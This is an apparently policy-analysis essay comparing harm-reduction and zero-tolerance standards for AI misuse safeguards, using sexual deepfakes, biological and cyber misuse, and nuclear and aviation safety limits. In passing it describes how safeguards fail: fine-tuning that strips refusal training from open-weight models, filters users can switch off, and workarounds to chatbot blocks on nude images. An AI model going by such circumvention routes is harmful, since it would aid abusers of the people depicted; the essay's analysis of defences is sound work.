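# Harm reduction and zero tolerance as standards for AI misuse safeguards: sexual deepfakes and catastrophic misuse compared

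## The two kinds of misuse and the safeguards against them

Misuse safeguards are measures that developers, other companies and governments take to stop people from using AI models to cause harm. They range from leaving dangerous material out of training data to banning or prosecuting users. Some of these harms are common and affect one person at a time, and sexual deepfakes are the best-known example. Others would be rare, but a single one, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, could kill many people. Developers use several of the same safeguards against both.

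### Sexual deepfakes

Nudification is the use of AI to turn a photo of a clothed real person into a fake nude or sexual image or video. It takes no skill. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, describe apps that accept a yearbook picture or a social media post and return an "undressed" version within minutes. The result is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual imagery of a real person made or shared without their consent. NCII also includes real photographs leaked by a former partner. The victims are mostly women and girls. The harms can include psychological injury and loss of reputation and money, and some victims withdraw from online life for fear of further harm. When the image shows a child, it is also child sexual abuse material. Campaigners dislike the common term "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" suggests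 that the person shown consented.

A sexual deepfake can harm the person it depicts even when every viewer knows it is fake. Labels and watermarks therefore do little for that person, though they help against fraud and false news.

### Catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The standard examples are biological weapons and large cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce, has chapters on both.

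In biology, the worry is that chatbots could let people without training attempt what only specialists could do before, by explaining published science, adapting it to the user's situation and helping when laboratory work goes wrong. How much this adds to the danger is disputed, because an attacker still has to get equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures, and some experts think those obstacles matter more than missing knowledge. In 2025 several leading developers still released new models with extra safeguards, because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice.

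There is less doubt that AI is being misused for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in their operations, though nobody has shown that it has made attacks more numerous or more severe overall. Most such attacks are theft or extortion. A catastrophic one would be something like a long shutdown of a country's power grid.

In both examples, the same capability has harmful and legitimate uses, which is mostly not true of nudification. The knowledge that could help make a weapon also helps make vaccines, and a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to the people who repair them as to attackers. A safeguard that blocks too much therefore hinders vaccine research and software repair. Adults may have consensual uses for sexual AI imagery, but it is hard to name a legitimate reason to make a nude image from a stranger's photo.

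### Hosted and open-weight release

Developers release AI models for public use in two main ways. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can therefore filter the traffic, watch for abuse, cut off an account, repair the model for everyone at once or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) anyone can download. People who download them can run the model unmonitored on a private computer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can remove safety training or add abilities the developer had left out.

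OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted model, while Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that August with open weights. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025), OpenAI had removed explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the generated images, required users to register, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no case in which anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stable Diffusion came with a licence and a filter for explicit images, but the licence was nearly unenforceable once people had downloaded the model, and users could turn the filter off. Modified versions soon became working tools for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Stability AI had also done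 far less to clean its training data, so the difference in misuse can't be attributed to open weights alone.

Hosting a model allows its developer to intervene against misuse, but does not guarantee that the developer will do so effectively. In late December 2025, users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, to produce sexualised images of women and children on a large scale. X then restricted the feature to paying subscribers, but according to Ding and colleagues, journalists found that the restriction covered only one of several ways to reach the same model.

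A developer can do little about misuse after an open-weight release. It can publish a safer version, but users can keep the old one. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person may already have the file or find it elsewhere. Most of the useful decisions therefore come before release. Kamachee and colleagues recommend testing how the model behaves after hostile fine-tuning and releasing it in stages. The developer would first offer hosted access, then hosted fine-tuning, and release the weights only after seeing how people misuse the model and patching what it can.

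The distinction between hosted and open-weight models is not absolute. Thieves who stole a hosted model's weights could run it as freely as an open-weight one, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. They also estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best hosted ones, so an ability that only hosted models have today may be available for download fairly soon.

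### The layers of safeguard

Safeguards can act at any point from a model's development to the aftermath of its misuse. The developer controls the earliest ones, and other companies and the state control the later ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, sorts developers' safeguards into three groups in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards keep a user from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep a dangerous user from reaching the system at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new attacks appear.

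The first safeguard is filtering training data, which developers use against both kinds of misuse. A model is bad at producing what was not in its training data. The undressing app DeepNude, from 2019, could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. A developer can therefore leave nudity out of an image generator's data, or research on dangerous viruses out of a language model's. Bengio and colleagues find that filtering works better for removing a whole field of knowledge than for preventing a narrow behaviour, and that large datasets are expensive to filter accurately. Unlike most safeguards, filtering remains effective when other people run an open-weight model themselves, though enough fine-tuning can restore the missing ability.

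Developers also use refusal training against both kinds of misuse, teaching the finished model to turn down harmful requests, including disguised ones. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) cites Meta's claim that its model Muse Spark refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. A related method, unlearning, trains the model further to suppress one particular ability. Researchers have tried it on both the making of realistic nudes and knowledge of biological threats. Fine-tuning can often undo either method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for ways to remove nudification from open-weight models so that later modification doesn't restore it.

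Input and output filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model and an answer before it reaches the user. DALL-E 2 used them against sexual images, and they made up much of the extra protection that developers added against biological misuse in 2025. They only apply to users who go through the developer's servers. Specialised biology models, many of them open-weight, often have no safeguards. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found them on 3% of 375 such tools.

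Developers also use account monitoring and bans against both kinds of misuse. These measures target users rather than the individual messages that filters screen. Developers block accounts that they link to known attackers, and they can suspend users whose requests form a suspicious pattern. A stricter version is to admit only vetted users, as Google DeepMind does by limiting its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers. Monitoring can shut out honest safety researchers along with abusers, and it too works only when the model runs on the developer's servers.

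The rules of hosting sites and app stores matter mainly for deepfakes, because nudification tools reach users through a chain of ordinary businesses. Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology in that chain, including search engines, advertising platforms and cloud services, and the providers of any of them can refuse to take part. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudification apps from their stores after press coverage. In spring 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models built to imitate real people; users then posted thousands of the banned models on Hugging Face. A hosting site can also delete a model that someone has adapted for weapons work. But a would-be attacker needs only one capable model and doesn't need advertisements or an app store, so fewer businesses can refuse to take part.

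Refusing to process payments works as a safeguard against sexual deepfakes because people sell nudification and need to get paid. Pressure from card processors helped bring about Civitai's ban, and in 2025 the attorneys general of 47 US states urged payment companies to cut off sellers of deepfake tools. No similar safeguard keeps an attacker from using a chatbot. The closest parallel for biological weapons is screening by suppliers of synthetic DNA, who can check orders to keep dangerous material from the wrong buyer. Screening has a large advantage over the safeguards above because it does not depend on which model the buyer used or whether that model's safeguards held.

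Takedown, too, exists only for deepfakes. When a victim reports an image, the platform removes it, within 48 hours under the US Take It Down Act. The harm has begun by then, but removal limits how far the image spreads. Removing content can't stop an epidemic, so the response to an attack is disease surveillance and medicines, or emergency repair in the case of cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues count these measures as societal resilience, not as AI safeguards.

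Criminal law covers both kinds of misuse. Making biological weapons and breaking into computers are crimes with or without AI, and most US state laws on sexual deepfakes punish the person who makes or shares the image. The threat of prison may do little to deter someone set on mass murder. Researchers also risk breaking the weapons laws when they measure how much a model would help an attacker, so they often test on harmless substitute tasks.

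Regulation can also apply to the companies. The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) covers both selling and using such a system. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers of AI systems must build in "adequate technical safeguards" before they sell in the EU.

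### Leakage and the two standards

Whether a safeguard or set of safeguards is adequate depends partly on its leakage, the share of harmful attempts that get past it. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a hosted model. Refusal training stops 900 of them, and an output filter catches 80 of the remaining 100. Leakage is then 10% for the refusal training, 20% for the filter and 2% for the two together, since 20 of the 1,000 attempts yield harmful output.

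Leakage is hard to measure outside a test. A developer can count the attempts it detects on its own servers but can only guess at the ones it misses, and nobody counts what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Leakage also does not measure consequences, so 20 fake nudes and 20 sets of usable weapons advice count as the same result.

The AI Security Institute advises developers to first write down what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. This doesn't settle how much failure to accept. Under a harm-reduction standard, a safeguard is good if it lowers total harm without unacceptable downsides, even if much harm remains. Under a zero-tolerance standard, a safeguard is adequate only if it keeps the chance of even one successful misuse below a very low limit.

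Kamachee and colleagues defend imperfect safeguards against deepfakes on the first of these grounds, arguing that an obstacle that stops many would-be abusers is worth having even though others get around it. Developers rely on much the same obstacles against biological and cyber misuse. Is a mix of imperfect safeguards that counts as progress against deepfakes also enough where a single success is a catastrophe?

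## Harm reduction: judging a safeguard by the abuse it prevents

The harm-reduction standard comes from drug policy, where the term first referred to programmes for people who continued to use drugs. Needle exchanges, for example, lower the risk of infection without requiring anyone to stop. Kamachee and colleagues use the standard to answer what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on new video generators are pointless because poorly safeguarded ones are already in circulation. Their defence of imperfect safeguards is a claim about total harm, so it matters what total harm means and whether anyone can measure it.

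### The definition from drug policy

In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), the policy scholar Robert MacCoun distinguished three ways of dealing with a risky behaviour. A government can discourage people from doing it at all, persuade them to do it less, or make each occasion less damaging. MacCoun and Peter Reuter later combined the three in a formula, which appears in *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of the tobacco study *Clearing the Smoke*:

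total harm = harm per use × uses per person × number of people who use

If 1,000 people take a drug 10 times a year and each use does 2 units of harm, the total is 20,000 units a year. Halving any one factor halves the total if the others stay the same, but often they don't. The same chapter describes research on airbags, which cut deaths in car accidents by between 14% and 26%. But more pedestrians and cyclists died, perhaps because better-protected drivers took more risks. Airbags still reduced total harm, though establishing that required counting the pedestrians and cyclists too.

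MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, call the total "macro harm" and the harm per use "micro harm". Needle exchanges aim to reduce micro harm. Policing, prevention and treatment can all lower macro harm, so MacCoun and Martin judge them by the same formula. For sexual deepfakes, the factors would be the number of people who make them, the number of images each person makes, and the average harm an image does to the person it shows.

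Harm reduction is compatible with a ban, although people often hear the term as permission. Whether the law allows an activity is separate from how much of it goes on and how bad each instance is. A state can try to reduce smoking while permitting it, or pay for clean needles while banning heroin. In *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, Caulkins and Reuter (1997) wanted the United States to make minimising total harm its overall objective, with reducing drug use as a principal means, and they pointed out that someone could defend a ban on tobacco on the same grounds.

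Deepfake policy forbids the act and judges safeguards by how much they reduce the number of images. Only takedown makes the act less harmful, by limiting how many people see an image. No measure makes nudification itself safer in the way a clean needle makes injecting drugs safer. Much of the argument in drug policy is about whether to count the harm that adults do to themselves, or even the pleasure they get. Neither question comes up with deepfakes, because all the harm falls on someone who had no part in the decision.

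### Stable Diffusion with and without sexual training data

The best evidence that a developer's safeguard made a difference comes from comparing two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained version 1.x on loosely filtered web data. Before training version 2.0, released in November 2022, it used a filter to remove adult content from the training images. Both versions are open-weight, so the comparison is between two downloadable models.

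Kamachee and colleagues searched CivitAI, the model-sharing site, for three sexual terms. The searches returned at least 179,345 images for version 1.x and 128 for version 2.x. One search reached the site's display limit of 100,000 results, so the real gap is probably larger. They also found 37,075 models that people had adapted for sexual content from version 1.x and 186 from version 2.x.

Much of this gap reflects popularity. Version 1.x has far more adapted models of every kind, so the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models is a better comparison. Kamachee and colleagues put it at 0.49 for version 1.x and 0.20 for version 2.x. Those ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual adaptations of version 1.x and about 930 of version 2.x. If people had adapted version 2.x for sexual content in the same proportion as version 1.x, there would have been about 456 sexual models instead of 186. The raw image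 counts therefore suggest that filtering cut sexual use by more than 99.9%, while the adjusted model counts suggest a cut of about 60%.

The adjusted figure may be too low. Version 2.x may have been unpopular partly because of the filter, and one Reddit user whom Kamachee and colleagues quote gave that as the reason people abandoned it. Dividing by popularity would then hide part of the filter's effect. (Others complained that the new version was also bad at celebrities and at artists' styles, so the filter was not the only reason.)

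A bigger problem with reading either number as abuse prevented is that people who gave up on version 2.x could still download version 1.x. The filter made version 2.x a poor tool for sexual images, but it may have had little effect on how many such images people made. The searches also picked up sexual images in general, including pictures of invented people. Kamachee and colleagues plausibly assume that these are a reasonable proxy for NCII, but the size of the effect on NCII could be quite different.

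The comparison is stronger evidence of what a developer could have done at the start. Had Stability AI filtered the data for version 1.0 as thoroughly, abusers would have had no earlier, unfiltered Stable Diffusion to go back to. They could have trained the model to produce nudity themselves, but that takes images, computing power and some skill. Early choices are also hard to reverse. LAION, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, came out in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024. People still use models trained on the original.

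A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is not enough to show that the filtering prevents abuse. Alibaba reported filtering all the training data of its open-weight video generator Wan 2.1 for sexual content, but gave no details and did not answer questions from Kamachee and colleagues. Among the ten families of open-weight video generators they compared on Reddit, Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the search hits in three sexual communities and 16% in three ordinary ones. The difference was much smaller on CivitAI, where nearly everyone used Wan and it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the rest.

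### Friction and the comparison with piracy

Kamachee and colleagues argue mainly that safeguards deter casual users. They cite research in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find pirated films. Other work found that people shifted towards legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the same should hold for nudification, perhaps more so because many of the perpetrators are teenagers. They also expect safeguards to have indirect benefits. If the large companies refuse to offer nudification, it stays a marginal activity, and the law can then single out people who deliberately break a safeguard.

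This is a good argument, but the effect of friction is easier to measure for piracy, because someone who gives up on a pirated film may buy a ticket or a subscription, and researchers can count those sales. Sales data can't show how many teenagers give up on making a fake nude of a classmate. Whether friction works also depends on how easily people can find another tool, and finding one is currently very easy.

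The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites where a user could upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexualised image or video. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, over 9 million of them on the largest site. Most offer a few free images and then charge, some as little as a dollar per picture. Of the 163 sites accessible in the UK, two verified users' ages. There are probably more such tools, since the count includes only sites that turn up in ordinary searches.

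The figure of forty million visitors is not a count of abusers, because the list includes face-swapping, photo-editing and clothes-changing tools that have other uses. Some visitors will have uploaded nothing, others will have made dozens of images, and a person who tried several sites may be counted several times. The total also depends heavily on which sites are included. The ten largest sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list had 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. The investigative outlet Indicator, which keeps its own list of nudification sites, reported just over 10 million visits to ten of the top ones in October 2025. The gap probably comes more from differences between the two lists than from growth over the winter.

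Indicator's figure was 4% higher than six months earlier. This increase doesn't show that the safeguards of 2025 failed, either, because traffic might have risen by 40% without them. Neither set of numbers shows how much activity the safeguards prevented, since both measure only the activity that took place.

### Advertisements and app stores

In June 2025 Meta announced that it was building technology to detect ads for nudification apps. Indicator later audited the results and found at least 11,336 such ads on Meta's platforms since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and left 1,616 up.

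This tally, which suggests leakage of about 14%, counts an ad as a success even if it ran for a week before Meta removed it. Meta removed the ads after they had started running, and Indicator reports that they reached millions of people. If the removed ads had already received most of their views, leakage by views would be close to 100%. On the other hand, the sample leaves out any ads that Meta rejected before they ran, so the company's screening may be better than the figure suggests. A proper estimate of leakage would require the number of ads submitted and the number of views received by those that got through.

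The audit's more damaging finding is that at least 5,909 of the ads, just over half, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta said that criminals keep changing their tactics. That may explain many of the other ads, but it is a weak explanation for those promoting names the company already had. Katie Paul, who directs the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, told Indicator that Meta could stop these ads before they run and earns money by not doing so.

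Even a perfect ad filter might not reduce abuse by much. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, display advertising accounted for 2.7% of visits to the ten largest sites and social media links for another 3.6%. About half the visits were direct, such as when people typed in the address, and a quarter came from unpaid search results. Some direct visitors may have learned the address from an ad, so ads probably lead to more visits than the 2.7% counted. Still, if friction works as it did with piracy, adding it to search engines looks more promising.

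App stores have done better recently. In March 2026, the institute's researchers easily found nudification apps by searching Apple's and Google's stores, although the Tech Transparency Project and others had already drawn attention to the problem. In June the same searches no longer returned them. The apps had become measurably less available, but nobody has counted how many would-be users gave up and how many went to one of the 181 websites.

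### Grok before and after the restrictions

The Grok scandal of winter 2025–26 comes closest to a test of safeguards on a hosted model. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, whose analysis Kamachee and colleagues cite, counted 7,751 sexualised images from Grok in one hour on 8 January 2026. X restricted the feature to paying users the next day, and further safeguards against "undressing" edits followed on 14 January.

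The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. It found more than 428,000 between 1 November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them from about the two weeks before 11 January. Users still posted over 33,000 of these requests in February and over 15,000 in March, but by then Grok appeared to have stopped producing what they asked for.

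If that is right, tens of thousands of public requests failed in two months, which is about as close to a count of prevented abuse as this field has. People made their requests in public replies and Grok answered in public, so both the attempts and the results were visible, which is rare. But the institute did not report what share of requests failed, and its search terms may have caught some harmless requests. It also could not see private use of Grok.

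The fall in requests is harder to interpret. Most of the requests came before the safeguards of 14 January, so those safeguards can't explain the whole decline. The paywall may have contributed, and so may fading interest, since requests had peaked along with the news coverage. The restrictions also did nothing about images that already existed. In late March the researchers could still find sexualised pictures on X that Grok had made in December.

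Earlier measurements had given little warning. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues compared how often Grok's video generator was mentioned in sexual and ordinary communities on Reddit. Its share in the sexual communities was 0.58 times its share in the ordinary ones, which made it look like less of a problem than the leading open-weight models. Within weeks, users were misusing a different feature, Grok's image editor, on a huge scale. A count of past misuse could not have included that feature.

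### The missing denominator

The abuse a safeguard prevents is the difference between how many images people would have made without it and how many they made with it in place. For sexual deepfakes, nobody has a good figure for either. Reports to authorities are a poor substitute. Reports involving generative AI to the main US clearing house for child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Abuse surely grew, but better detection and more diligent reporting would also raise the count, which includes other offences, such as using AI to write grooming guides.

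Drug researchers have a milder version of the same problem. Caulkins and Reuter judged the available measures of drug use to be poor and the measures of harm worse, even though the US government was then spending about $14 million a year on two large surveys of drug use. Harms such as battered children and burglaries have no common unit, so nobody can add them up. Use and harm can also move in opposite directions. US surveys showed steep declines in the number of cocaine users during a period when emergency-room cases involving cocaine rose sharply. MacCoun and Martin's explanation is that most users take little, while a small group of heavy users causes most of the harm.

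Nudification could follow the same pattern. Suppose that 900 casual users make 2 images each and 100 committed users make 50 each, for a total of 6,800 images. A new safeguard that stops 90% of the casual users and none of the committed ones would reduce the number of perpetrators by 81% but the number of images by only 24%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how skewed the real distribution is. But the institute's researchers found that a common motive for posting such images was to humiliate the woman as publicly as possible, and people with that motive seem less likely than a curious teenager to give up at a small obstacle. On the other hand, a single fake nude that goes round a school may do its victim more harm than the fiftieth fake of a film star, in which case stopping casual users would prevent more harm than the image count suggests.

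A repeated survey of victims would help more than further traffic counts. It would record harm whichever tool the perpetrator used, so a move from one app to another would not be mistaken for a fall in abuse, though it would miss victims who never learn that an image exists. Until someone runs such a survey, the claim that a deepfake safeguard lowers total harm will usually rest on a reasonable argument about how casual users behave, rather than on a measured fall in abuse.

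### What the law requires of safeguards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban on nudification systems to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A company may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make sexual images of real people without their consent, whatever safeguards it has. The ban covers general image generators and chatbots only under certain conditions.

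According to the text that Jarovsky quotes, the rule applies only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using the system without significant technical modification. The provider must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" that outcome and to correct misuse once it is discovered. The preamble, which guides interpretation but is not itself a rule, explains that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. So the EU does not require safeguards to be perfect.

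How effective a safeguard must be remains unclear. "Reliably prevent" is more demanding than "sufficiently reduce", but neither phrase comes with a number, so a provider whose filters let through 2% of attempts cannot tell from the text whether it complies. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so companies are already subject to the rule while its official explanation is still a draft.

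The rules on circumvention are more definite. Providers must anticipate foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. A trick that any user could type into a chatbot therefore counts against the provider, while retraining an open-weight model generally does not. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that a person who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model becomes liable for the result as though it were a new system. This partly addresses the concerns of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which had warned that holding open-source developers responsible for every conceivable misuse would cripple research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver also notes that users can get around the blocks OpenAI and Google put on requests for nude images. That alone doesn't make the companies'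 products illegal in the EU, but the companies must take reasonable corrective action once a workaround comes to light.

Child sexual abuse material is the hardest test of this reading because it is the usual example of zero tolerance. Zero tolerance here means that no amount is lawful, even with consent. The EU regulation allows only narrow exceptions, such as for criminal investigations and for testing whether a system complies with the ban. Yet it applies the same "reasonable and adequate" test to general-purpose systems that could produce this material, judging their safeguards by whether they sufficiently reduce the likelihood of that happening.

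The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove each image within 48 hours of a victim's report, so a platform can't defend itself by pointing to the thousands of others it took down on time. In that respect the act is stricter than the EU ban. But the duty begins only after someone has published the image and the victim has found it, so a platform could meet every deadline in a year when the number of images doubled. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said when the EU ban took effect that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Some US law comes closer to the European approach. An Arkansas act from April 2025 lets the attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if it lacked "reasonable safeguards".

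The EU ban is a few days old, so there is no evidence yet about its effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but enforcement is mostly up to national authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. The European Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta, under a separate law called the Digital Services Act, what they are doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

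### Whether the remaining abuse is tolerated

An objection to this counting is that preventing most abuse does not lessen the harm to the remaining victims. A safeguard that stops 900 of 1,000 fake nudes is a great improvement by the harm-reduction standard, but each person in the other 100 images still suffers the whole harm. The EU regulation calls such material "sexual violence and abuse against individuals", and people do not normally judge protection against sexual violence by its average success.

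The objection goes beyond how harm is distributed, since a total of measurable harms would also leave out acts that people consider wrong for other reasons. MacCoun and Martin repeat a thought experiment about a drug that gives half an hour of pleasure and has no bad effects. Anyone who would still call its use immoral objects to something other than harm. The equivalent here is a fake nude that its maker never shows to anyone and that the victim never hears about. Many people would say that it still wrongs her. The EU ban is consistent with that view, because it depends on whether she consented to the making of the image, not on whether anyone saw it.

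No safeguard can meet the objection if it means that no image may ever get through. Even coming close would require withdrawing all general image editors and open-weight image models, and people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. Caulkins and Reuter made a similar point about the slogan "Drug Free America". They argued that an unattainable goal is little help in choosing among three proposals when none of them will reach it.

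A more modest version of the objection is compatible with harm reduction. On this view, totals can guide where to put effort, but they never make the remaining cases acceptable, and each image is still a wrong that somebody has to answer for. The law mostly follows this pattern. The person who made the image can face prosecution, the platform has to remove it, and the provider has to fix the weakness even if its overall record is good.

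Some speeding is accepted in principle, whereas leakage in nudification safeguards is tolerated only because it is too hard to prevent. *Principles of Harm Reduction* observes that nobody calls for a "speeding free society", and that speeding has a benefit, since it saves time. Many drivers would oppose a device that made speeding impossible, even if it were free. Hardly anyone would defend nudification in that way. And because the EU's test refers to the state of the art, providers have to adopt better safeguards as these become available, so abuse that was too hard to prevent last year does not stay excusable.

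But how much abuse people suffer also depends on policy choices. The preamble to the EU regulation defends the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression and on the freedom to run a business, and says that providers may go on developing the technical capabilities. Kamachee and colleagues say they want large reductions in abuse without a prohibition on powerful open-weight models, which they value for research and for spreading power more widely. A stricter rule would prevent more abuse, but legislators and researchers have decided against it because of the burden it would place on other people. They have accepted some abuse, without approving of it, to keep image generators widely available.

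That defence covers only abuse that would be hard to prevent, which excludes the 5,909 ads for names that Indicator had already given to Meta. Checking new ads against a list of known offenders takes little effort and blocks few legitimate ads, so a company that doesn't do it also fails the harm-reduction standard.

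## Zero tolerance: what it can mean

A harm reduction standard allows some misuse to get through. That looks far too lenient for biological weapons, and people usually call the alternative zero tolerance. The term covers at least four demands, and a safeguard can meet one of them while badly failing another. The four are that the authorities punish every attempt, that a safeguard lets no harmful output through, that no catastrophe ever happens, and that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a stated ceiling.

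### Four demands under one name

In everyday use, zero tolerance means punishing every attempt, as when a school expels any pupil who brings a knife. The law on child sexual abuse material comes close to this. But punishing every attempt doesn't necessarily prevent harm. If a man plans a biological attack with a chatbot's help, carries it out and goes to prison for life, the police have caught everyone who tried, but thousands of people are dead. Now suppose hundreds of anonymous users ask a chatbot for help with a weapon and get nothing useful, because its developer left the relevant research out of the training data. None of them is identified or punished, yet the chance of an attack may remain tiny.

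Zero leakage means that no harmful output gets through, but it doesn't guarantee a low risk of catastrophe. Even if a hosted model's filters caught every dangerous request for as long as the model was in service, thieves who copied the weights would escape the filters, so a developer with poor computer security may still leave the risk too high. The risk can also stay low when safeguards fail. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) recalls an experiment in which two people with physics doctorates designed plausible nuclear weapons from published literature alone. Had a chatbot produced those designs, its safeguards would have failed completely, but the designers would still have needed nuclear material, which is much harder to get, so the probability of an explosion could have stayed very low.

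The demand that no catastrophe ever happens judges safeguards by outcomes, but a bad safeguard can have a good outcome by luck. In January 1961 a US bomber carrying two nuclear weapons broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports that one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, and that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them. A single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Engineers knew of other flights on which shorted wires or human error had put that switch in the wrong position. The risk had plainly been too high, even though there was no nuclear explosion. A good safeguard can also have a bad outcome, since an event with a one-in-a-million chance may happen the first time. And a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know the outcome.

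### The numbers for nuclear weapons and airliners

Engineers who fear even a single failure still set a limit on its probability. The US Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (August 2026) contains the current US limits for accidental nuclear detonation. Under normal conditions, a new or refurbished weapon may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating prematurely during its lifetime. In an accident, such as a crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million per accident. A separate limit of one in a million applies when the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point. The department still tells its staff to "prevent" detonations, but concedes that the word implies "an absolute assurance that cannot be guaranteed".

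These limits date from 1968. Before then, as Weaver describes, US agencies had many probability estimates but hadn't agreed on what to estimate. Some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation once an accident had happened, and others included the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure was for one weapon or all of them, or for a year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set both the limits and their units.

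The total risk allowed depends on whether the limit is per weapon or per accident. In a stockpile of 5,000 weapons, a limit of one in a billion per weapon allows a total risk of up to one in 200,000 over the weapons' lifetimes. The limit per accident doesn't cap the total, which rises with the number of accidents. Weaver counts over 30 accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960. Thirty accidents at one in a million each would add up to about one in 33,000.

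US regulations require any catastrophic failure in an airliner to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), Federal Aviation Administration guidance for manufacturers, defines this as a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. A failure counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit applies to each such failure separately, not to crashes in general.

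British regulators worked out the figure in the 1960s for Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the design of aircraft systems. They therefore set a limit of one in 10 million for all such faults together. Adding up every possible fault would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, one in a billion.

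The number began as a fraction of the accident rate at the time, divided by a convenient guess. It is also less strict than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, flies 90 million hours. A single fault exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet, and 100 such faults would cause about nine disasters. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not treat it as a target for the accident rate.

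Part of the reason may be that other rules apply alongside the number. The design must not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. A calculation that a failure is improbable is also not enough if experience indicates that it can happen. The Department of Energy has a similar rule for work on nuclear explosives, under which every credible route to an accidental detonation should have two independent measures, each able to interrupt it. A senior official must approve any exceptions.

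Such rules are necessary because nobody can confirm a one-in-a-billion probability by counting. When engineers at Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, examined the problem around 1968, far too few weapons had been in accidents to prove anything. They then tested how components behave in fires and crashes, and found that some of their basic assumptions were false. Their eventual design combines several safety subsystems. Two subsystems that each fail once in a thousand times will both fail once in a million times, but only if the failures are independent, which Weaver says becomes harder to ensure as complexity grows. Elise Rowan adds that such assessments are partly subjective and may not take enough account of human error. Adoption was also slow, and in 1990 only half the weapons in the US stockpile had the new design.

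### Deliberate attack

Both sets of numbers are about accidents. The FAA includes bird strikes and lightning among the outside events that a manufacturer must consider, but leaves out sabotage and other intentional acts. The nuclear limits cover detonations that nobody ordered and that happen before the weapon has received the signals that enable it.

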